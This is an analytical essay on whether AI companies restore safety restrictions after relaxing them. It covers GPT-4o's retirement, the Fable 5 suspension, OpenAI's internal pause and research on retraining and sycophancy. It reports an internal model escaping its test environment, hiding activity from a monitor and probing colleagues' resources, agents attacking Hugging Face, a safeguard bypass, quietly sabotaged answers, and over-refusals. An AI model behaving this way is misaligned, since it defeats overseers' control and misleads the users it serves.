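| OpenAI plans erotica for adults | October 2025 | Staff, investors | 5 months | OpenAI shelved the plan before launch | Old limits apply, with no launch date |
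| Grok edits photographs of real people | December 2025 | Governments, regulators | About 3 weeks | Public images fell sharply, but the chatbot still complied | Ofcom and the EU are investigating |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | February 2026 | Safety researchers and bloggers | None | | Anthropic is slowing down by choice |
| OpenAI signs its Pentagon agreement | February 2026 | Users | 3 days | OpenAI announced limits on surveillance | Military work continues |

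In each of the five reversals, somebody could hurt the company for relaxing its restrictions. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off Grok, studios could sue over Sora 2, and users could delete ChatGPT. The lawsuits against OpenAI had made the adult mode look dangerous before anyone used it. Google's block on Disney's characters, which followed a legal letter, also fits this pattern.

The people who objected to the three surviving changes had much less leverage. A blogger can criticise Anthropic's policy, but he isn't a large customer and can't sue over a voluntary promise.

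Visibility may matter as much as power in whether a loosened restriction is restored. Anyone could see a Grok post praising Hitler, or a photo Grok had edited to undress someone, and share it as proof. Deleting a sentence from a policy produces no such evidence, and the effects may appear only years later, in classified work that outsiders never see. Someone who uninstalled ChatGPT in March 2026 may not have noticed OpenAI's policy change two years earlier.

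A third explanation is that the companies reversed changes when doing so took little work or gave up little revenue. xAI deleted one line, and OpenAI gave up an adult mode that had earned nothing. Restoring the ban on military use would mean abandoning contracts. The three explanations overlap too much for eight cases to separate them, especially as quick reversals get more press than slow ones. A better test than any of these cases would be a relaxation that was profitable and plainly harmful, but hurt only people without legal or political power.

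The Grok case comes closest to that test. Many of the women and children in the pictures had little power over xAI, but governments acted on their behalf. X removed the public images that had caused the outcry but left much of the capability in place. In the military cases, the US government is unlikely to act for the people affected, because it is the customer that benefits from the looser rules.

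## Fast reversals driven by user protest, government order and internal incidents

The companies that reversed deliberate relaxations in 2025 and 2026 all tightened their limits or kept an old limit in place. Outside pressure can also push a company to loosen a limit. In August 2025, users got OpenAI to bring back the flattering GPT-4o about a day after GPT-5 replaced it. In June 2026, Anthropic came under pressure both to loosen and to tighten limits within a week, first from developers who objected to a limit on its new model and then from the US government, which had learned of a way around the model's safeguards.

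### GPT-4o's return

Starting on 7 August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from each ChatGPT account when it received GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period and that old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to its models.

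An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace the older models so that users wouldn't have to choose one for each task. OpenAI also had safety reasons to prefer GPT-5. It had admitted the week before that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* records that OpenAI also credited GPT-5 with reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. Removing GPT-4o was therefore partly a restriction, because users could no longer choose the more flattering model.

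At about noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for $20-a-month Plus subscribers. He said he would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August, it was back by default for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, who could cancel, while free users stayed on GPT-5. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some subscribers were cancelling. Computing costs may also partly explain the decision, since Altman cited them when he kept GPT-4.5, another older model, only on the $200-a-month plan.

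Some of the complaints had little to do with flattery. Willison quoted a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, includes a writer's complaint that GPT-5 had pretended to read their story. Willison (2025) also reproduced a post in which Altman explained that the system for choosing between GPT-5 models had broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI could have fixed that fault without bringing GPT-4o back, so complaints from that day are a rather noisy measure of how much users missed the old model.

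### What the protesters missed

Studies of social media posts from the protest give widely different estimates of how much of it was about emotional attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts from the first two days, half of them in Japanese. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* followed the same hashtag in 38 languages until the end of March 2026.

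| Study | Posts classified | Period | Posts expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito, Japanese posts | 74 | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% |
| Naito, English posts | 76 | 8–9 August 2025 | 38% |
| Lai | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* | 57,419 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. The 15% includes only posts that gave trust or an ongoing relationship as a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and 60% of the posts in that study gave no reason. Among posts that gave a reason, the share was 37%. Naito attributes the difference between Japanese and English posts to culture, which is plausible but hard to establish from 150 posts.

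About 13% of the posts Lai studied described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to losing their choice of model. Users' rights came up in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of them.

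These results suggest that OpenAI's handling of the change caused some of the anger. Naito recommends a short period when users can use both models, and Lai suggests optional access to the old one. If they are right, a few months' warning might have let OpenAI retire GPT-4o in 2025 with much less trouble.

Naito also argues that safety changes become commercially and politically difficult once many users are attached to a model, so a developer has only a limited time to make them easily. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a similar warning from a researcher, who thinks a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its removal. A flattering chatbot can win more defenders among its customers than one that praises Hitler. Naito's posts come from only two days, so they can't show that later changes became harder. OpenAI's actions over the next six months are better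 evidence.

None of the samples represents ChatGPT's users in general. The posts in Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and those in the largest study from 6,270, at a time when about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI later attributed GPT-4o's return to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", so a fairly small group of paying customers was apparently enough to reverse the company's decision.

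### The second retirement

In September 2025, OpenAI began to limit GPT-4o again without removing it. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This restricted GPT-4o in the conversations where flattery was probably most dangerous but left it available for fiction and brainstorming. Protesters noticed the change, and about 8% of the posts studied in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* were mainly about this kind of intervention.

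OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the August complaints and given users more control over tone. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but did not specify whether it meant 0.1% of all users or of the paying users who could choose the model. If it meant all users, the share of paying users who chose GPT-4o was higher than 0.1%.

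Users got 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI later gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*, so 15 days was rather short to count as "plenty of notice". Posting under #keep4o peaked around the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people were trying to build their own replacements.

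OpenAI went ahead despite the protests. Four days later it also removed the API model that had tracked ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. The protesters probably had less leverage by then, since most people had moved to newer models.

GPT-4o's retirement in 2026 is in one respect better evidence of a lasting restriction than the April 2025 rollback, because OpenAI removed the model despite loud objections and didn't bring it back. The Decoder judged in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) that the model was probably gone for good. But about six months earlier, OpenAI had reversed its first retirement of the model within a day. The August protest also had some lasting effect, even though it failed to save the model. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI then set out to make GPT-5 "warmer" but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

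### Fable 5's hidden limit

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of its Mythos class that the general public could use. The company had earlier considered these models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities. When Fable 5's safeguards caught a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, the user saw a notice and a less powerful model answered.

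Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. If someone asked for help with infrastructure for training large models, for example, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that the limit avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms of use.

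The backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage". Some critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

Within about two days, Anthropic promised to tell users when the limit applied. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, and other reporters described this as a retreat, but it was narrow because Anthropic did not agree to drop the limit. The company also warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked while it refined its classifiers.

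The change addresses the complaint about concealment. A researcher who gets an open refusal can try another tool, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it. But the change doesn't help critics who objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the AI research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, thought concentrating these capabilities would slow science down.

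The limit may also have been more effective while it was hidden, because users who can see when it applies can rephrase a request until it no longer does. If so, the protest slightly weakened the restriction without removing it. Either way, Anthropic gave up little, because the limit affected so little traffic and stayed in force.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had released it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The ban, imposed under national security export controls, covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends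 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone late that day. Its other Claude models kept running. Like Microsoft's five-turn cap on Bing Chat, the shutdown was quick but much broader than the problem, since it cut off Americans as well as the foreign users the order covered.

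The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It is hard to tell how serious the government considered this, because its letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details. But it evidently thought the danger to national security was too great to leave the models available while Anthropic worked on a fix. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that talks since the government acted had made "significant progress".

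Anthropic considered the weakness minor. It argued that the method worked only for a narrow purpose and did not unlock the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart. It also found that weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier model releases, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

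The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's best argument, because withholding something that other models freely provide achieves little. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own AI testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If this is a fair summary, the department's specialists may have been less alarmed than the order implied, although safeguards that are strong overall can still have a gap worth closing.

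There was no agreed scale for settling the argument. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a weakness on four things: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first. A scale like this would have been useful in June, but Anthropic proposed it just after a dispute it was involved in, so someone else should probably check how the four scores are weighted.

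The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it. It came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 was already unusually strict because Anthropic had set its original classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Within days of the return, some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Anthropic promised to get better at telling legitimate requests from misuse.

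GPT-4o returned and Fable 5 was suspended because the pressure came from groups with opposite aims. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI wanted more freedom to choose a model, while the Commerce Department wanted tighter control and could keep Fable 5 off the market until it was satisfied. Both companies responded within about a day.

The suspension shows that a government can make a developer withdraw a widely available model within hours. Withdrawal was easier in this case because Fable 5 was only three days old and customers could fall back on other Claude models. The suspension did not restore an earlier restriction, because Anthropic had not loosened the safeguard beforehand and there was no earlier version of the new classifier to return to.

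The order doesn't seem to have specified what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted, and Anthropic and the government worked this out over the following weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses a link to Amazon's board, argues that companies need to know in advance what standards they must meet. That seems right even if the government was correct to act. Without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether the controls ended because the model had become safe enough or because the negotiations had gone well.

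### OpenAI's internal pause

The same question arises when a company pauses a model on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an experimental model built to work unaided for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions meant to keep it from acting outside its test environment. In another case, it disguised part of its activity from an automated check. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem.

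OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Nobody outside the company was using it, so OpenAI had no customers to compensate. The post gives no date for the pause, so outsiders can't tell how quickly OpenAI acted or how long the pause lasted.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of the model's actions. Earlier controls had mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review what the model has done.

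Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It concluded that it could restore limited access under continued monitoring.

Access therefore resumed once the safeguards had improved and had missed nothing OpenAI considered serious. The post doesn't mention any standard the company set beforehand, how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught. OpenAI also built the safeguards, chose the test and rated the failures. In one of the misses that it rated as low-severity, but someone else might not have, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing resources for no good reason.

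Another weakness of the replays, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay without a serious incident may be partly due to luck. Running each situation many times would reduce this problem.

OpenAI could have set a precise standard after the pause began and before it ran the replays, though it would be unfair to expect one earlier, since nobody had foreseen the failure. For example, it could have required the monitor to catch at least 95% of serious incidents in 200 replays (both numbers are invented), with the results rated by people who had not built the monitor. Publishing a similar standard would let outsiders see whether OpenAI had met it or had lowered it because staff wanted the model back.

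OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, which is encouraging, but it has also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. The company says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but the post includes no measurements from before and after the adjustments.

On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because its automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. The update had been deployed less than a week earlier and was meant to improve the length of answers. This was a strict rollback, and it suggests that OpenAI can act on an internal warning before there is a public outcry. As with the GPT-4o update withdrawn that April, OpenAI had no reason to want the fault.

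By August 2026, OpenAI's conditions for resuming work were somewhat clearer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI assessed individual pieces of work before letting them resume, and kept a significant number on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. It is easier to check whether a system has stronger isolation and tighter network restrictions than whether the remaining failures are minor, but OpenAI was still doing the checking itself.

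## Experiments on retraining models and on what users prefer

In most of the quick reversals in 2025 and 2026, the company switched off a feature, deleted a line or reloaded an earlier version. A developer that wants to restore a restriction a year after relaxing it may have none of these options. It would have to train the restriction back into its current model and keep it there, even if users preferred the looser version. Researchers have tested parts of both problems in controlled experiments.

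### Training a restriction back in

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues training with a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, and training shifts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. To restore a refusal, a developer would pair requests the model should turn down with refusals. The developer would also include harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The same weights also produce the model's code, tone and factual answers, so a change aimed at one behaviour can alter others.

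The most encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a misaligned version of GPT-4o on secure code. After about 120 examples, it no longer gave misaligned answers in their tests. But GPT-4o had been through OpenAI's post-training before the researchers trained it on insecure code, so the good examples may have revived behaviour it had learnt earlier. That could not happen in a newer model that never had the restriction.

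Older work is less encouraging about whether trained-in restrictions last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning that when trained further, they tend to return to what they learnt in pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training.

Their theoretical argument treats a model as a compressor of data, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Let D₁ be the large pre-training dataset, D₂ the small dataset that teaches safe behaviour, and D₃ some new training data. The quantities γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂. For small l, the central result is:

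dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means the two sides are of the same order of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data. Then as the model trains on new data, its fit to the safety data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same pull.

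The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, but developers train in stages. It also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the researchers call this assumption its main theoretical weakness. Their experiments are therefore more useful than the theorem for judging what would happen to a real model.

In the first set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by training loss, which is lower when a model fits its training examples better. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, but others were substantial, such as 0.2268 against 0.3229.

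This result is less encouraging for restoration than it sounds, because the earlier versions in this experiment had less training in the desired behaviour. A developer restoring a restriction usually wants to move towards more of that behaviour.

In the second set of experiments, which is closer to the problem, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe. Most of the decline came early, and safety then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the models were trained to write positive film reviews and then given negative examples.

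Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the effect was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. Commercial models are far larger and have much more elaborate post-training, so extending the trend to them would be risky. The researchers also deliberately trained the models on unsafe answers, which a developer trying to keep a restriction would not do.

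Ordinary updates could still weaken a restriction that a developer had trained back into a model. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning a model even on harmless data can weaken its safety training. The developer would at least need to test the restriction again after every update.

OpenAI's researchers improved a model's behaviour with very little data, and Ji and colleagues needed only fairly little to make it worse. If both results hold for large commercial models, a restriction may take little data to train back in and also be easy to lose again. Retraining might not always work, though, because Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that some deliberately trained behaviours survive later safety training.

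### Why reloading is easier than repairing

Developers who change a model's behavior to repair it can damage something useful. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found an example with factual sycophancy, where a model accepts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject.

Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and added a claim that supported a particular answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source that seemed reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a search tool. In half of the questions in the main comparison, the model had first answered incorrectly and the claim supported the correct answer, so switching to that answer would have been an improvement.

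| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better on a test that measured only sycophancy, but it also ignored most suggestions from credible sources, including ones it should have accepted.

The researchers then tried using system prompts to make the models less sycophantic. Although these prompts mentioned only the user, the models also became less likely to accept claims from reliable sources. The decline in sycophancy and the decline in acceptance of reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87. In open-weight models, removing a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy left general ability mostly intact but made the models worse at accepting reliable corrections.

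OpenAI used a similar prompt as a stopgap in April 2025, when it told GPT-4o to avoid sycophantic flattery. That prompt did not necessarily make GPT-4o more stubborn, because Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with false facts, which may involve different weights from praise for a bad business plan. But a developer that tests only for sycophancy would not detect an increase in stubbornness.

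Reloading an old version avoids this problem. It restores the exact weights the developer used before, so the old restriction returns along with the rest of the model's earlier behaviour, and the developer doesn't need to know which behaviours are connected.

Reloading an older model loses every improvement made since, which is why OpenAI went back no further than its March version of GPT-4o. That loss grows with each release, while the cost of fine-tuning the current model probably stays about the same. Reloading is clearly the better way to fix a recent mistake, but to restore a restriction that was relaxed a year ago, a developer would probably have to retrain the current model and accept some risk of side effects.

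None of these experiments included commercial pressure. The researchers wanted the safer behaviour back and gave up nothing to get it, since the misaligned GPT-4o had no customers and nobody had promised investors that it would grow. The results are evidence about whether a willing developer could retrain a restriction into a model, which is a necessary condition for restoring it, but not about whether a company that chose to relax the restriction would be willing to do so.

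### Do people prefer the looser version?

A company's willingness to restore a restriction depends partly on its users. If they prefer the model without it, they will rate that version higher and subscribe to it more, even when it serves them badly. Sycophancy is the best-studied example.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four personal disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, the forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like,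 and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

The third experiment was more realistic. Each of its 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a flattering chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and others got one that could express disapproval.

The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version in points on seven-point scales.

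| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
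| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred and trusted the flattering model, although the preference was modest. In the live chats, they rated its quality about 9% higher and their likelihood of returning about 13% higher. Flattery had a larger effect on their judgement and raised their belief that they had been right by about 25%. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

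A warm tone did not change how much the reply swayed people's views of the dispute. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labeling replies as AI-written or changing their style would therefore probably not solve the problem.

Many participants did not recognise flattery, and some described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Stanford University (2026) suggests that this is partly because the models' answers rarely stated outright that users were right. When a user admitted pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model's answer called his behaviour unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. If people can't recognise flattery, they can't deliberately correct for it when they rate an answer.

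The comparison may exaggerate how strongly a developer's users would prefer flattery in practice. The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, and many people would prefer a friendly answer to a telling-off. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. A developer could try to write answers that disagree kindly and give practical advice, and users might like those nearly as much as flattery.

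In a letter to Science, a critic named Meng pointed out that humans are also likely to be sycophantic, and that a less flattering AI might seem less empathetic and useful. Simanaitis Says (2026), a personal blog, quotes the researchers' reply, in which they concede that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants at once. This mostly affects the study's finding that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and matters less for the experiments because they compared two versions of an AI with each other.

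A smaller study, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), found no preference for an agreeable chatbot. It asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable one but rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a preference of half a point. Or perhaps flattery is less attractive when the subject is a faulty program instead of one's own behaviour. In that case, the pressure from users would be strongest in personal conversations, which is where most of the protesters who missed GPT-4o for emotional reasons had used it.

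These studies measured what people said after one session. A stated intention to return is weaker evidence than actual return visits, which OpenAI observed in its A/B test of the April update. People who followed bad advice might also trust the chatbot less a month later if the argument with their partner had got worse.

The studies also did not test whether companies will restore restrictions when user preference gives them a reason not to. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, but no developer took part in the experiments, and Fortune (2026) reported that none of the companies whose models the researchers tested commented directly on the paper. OpenAI withdrew an update that users in its test had preferred and trained GPT-5 to flatter less, but it then brought GPT-4o back for subscribers who missed it.

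Findings about flattery also don't generalise to every restriction. For example, few ChatGPT users benefit directly from OpenAI's decision to allow military use, and some deleted the app over the company's Pentagon contract. The pressure to keep allowing military use comes from other customers.

### Are user ratings the cause?

OpenAI blamed the April 2025 fault partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This fits a common view of what causes sycophancy. A 2024 Anthropic paper, quoted by Fortune, concluded that human preference judgements probably contribute to it. Two papers from late 2026 question how large a part they play.

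Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured when sycophancy appeared during the training of three small open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B). They could do this because the developers had published a copy of each model from each stage of training. Their three tests checked whether a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, whether it agreed with the user's opinions, and whether it gave excessive validation in personal advice.

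Preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, changed sycophancy surprisingly little. On every test, each model's sycophancy score before this stage was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in most of the others. The earlier supervised stage used between 7 and 43 times as many examples and included the most sycophantic datasets.

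Human preferences may still have influenced these models indirectly, because developers often use larger commercial models to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and those larger models have had preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence. Their models are also much smaller than GPT-4o, and none was trained on thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users.

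In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for the preference in three collections of human choices between AI answers. They scored how far each answer agreed with the user. For moral or personal claims that were plainly wrong, the last column of the table gives the share of choices in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

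| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for wrong moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

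The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

But Chatbot Arena, the collection closest to OpenAI's situation, gives the least reassuring result. It records the choices of ordinary users, who are free to pick whichever answer they like, and they clearly favoured agreement with wrong moral claims. Across all of Chatbot Arena's comparisons, leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning applies the same signal repeatedly, so even this small advantage may be enough to shift a model's behaviour. The researchers did not train a model on this data, so they can't say how far it would shift.

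The researchers also trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge instead of user ratings. The judge used written standards for 20 qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony. One version of each standard rewarded the quality and another rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judges rewarded the quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those whose judges rewarded the opposite. The gap had grown steadily during training. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones gave mixed results. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can produce some sycophancy through its own written standards, without any user ratings.

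Personal information had a larger effect. Putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so these figures don't measure what happens in ordinary use, but they do support OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

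Shapira and colleagues found that their models deferred to a user's false claim about as often when told that the user would never see the answer. This is a further reason to doubt that approval is the whole explanation.

The 2026 papers neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's account, because they are mostly about why models flatter at all, while OpenAI was explaining why one update made the flattery worse. A model could learn most of its sycophancy early in training and still become noticeably more sycophantic when its developer adds a signal that rewards approval. The Chatbot Arena and memory results make OpenAI's explanation somewhat more plausible for that update, while Yang and colleagues' results make it less plausible that user ratings are the main source of flattery in general. OpenAI could test its account by retraining the April update without the thumbs ratings and comparing the two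 versions. Outside researchers could run a similar test by adding such ratings to OLMo 3 at different weights.

If Yang and colleagues' findings also hold for larger models, removing the ratings would only return a model to the level of flattery it had learnt before, much as OpenAI's rollback returned users to a version of GPT-4o that still flattered them. To reduce flattery well below that level, a developer might have to change the examples it uses much earlier in training, which takes far longer than a rollback.

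## How much the cases can prove

Researchers have tested whether a developer could train a restriction back into a model, but not whether a company would want to after loosening it on purpose. The quick reversals at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI may seem to answer the second question, because they were real decisions with revenue and reputation at stake. The full argument from those cases has four premises and a conclusion.

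1. All three companies stopped the unwanted behaviour of a public model within days.
2. In doing so, they restored a restriction.
3. The three cases are a fair sample of how developers respond when a released model causes trouble.
4. Whatever made these reversals quick would also be present after a deliberate relaxation.
5. So a developer that loosens a restriction on purpose can restore it within days.

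The first premise is sound, as long as "stopped" doesn't mean "repaired", since the repairs at Google and OpenAI took months.

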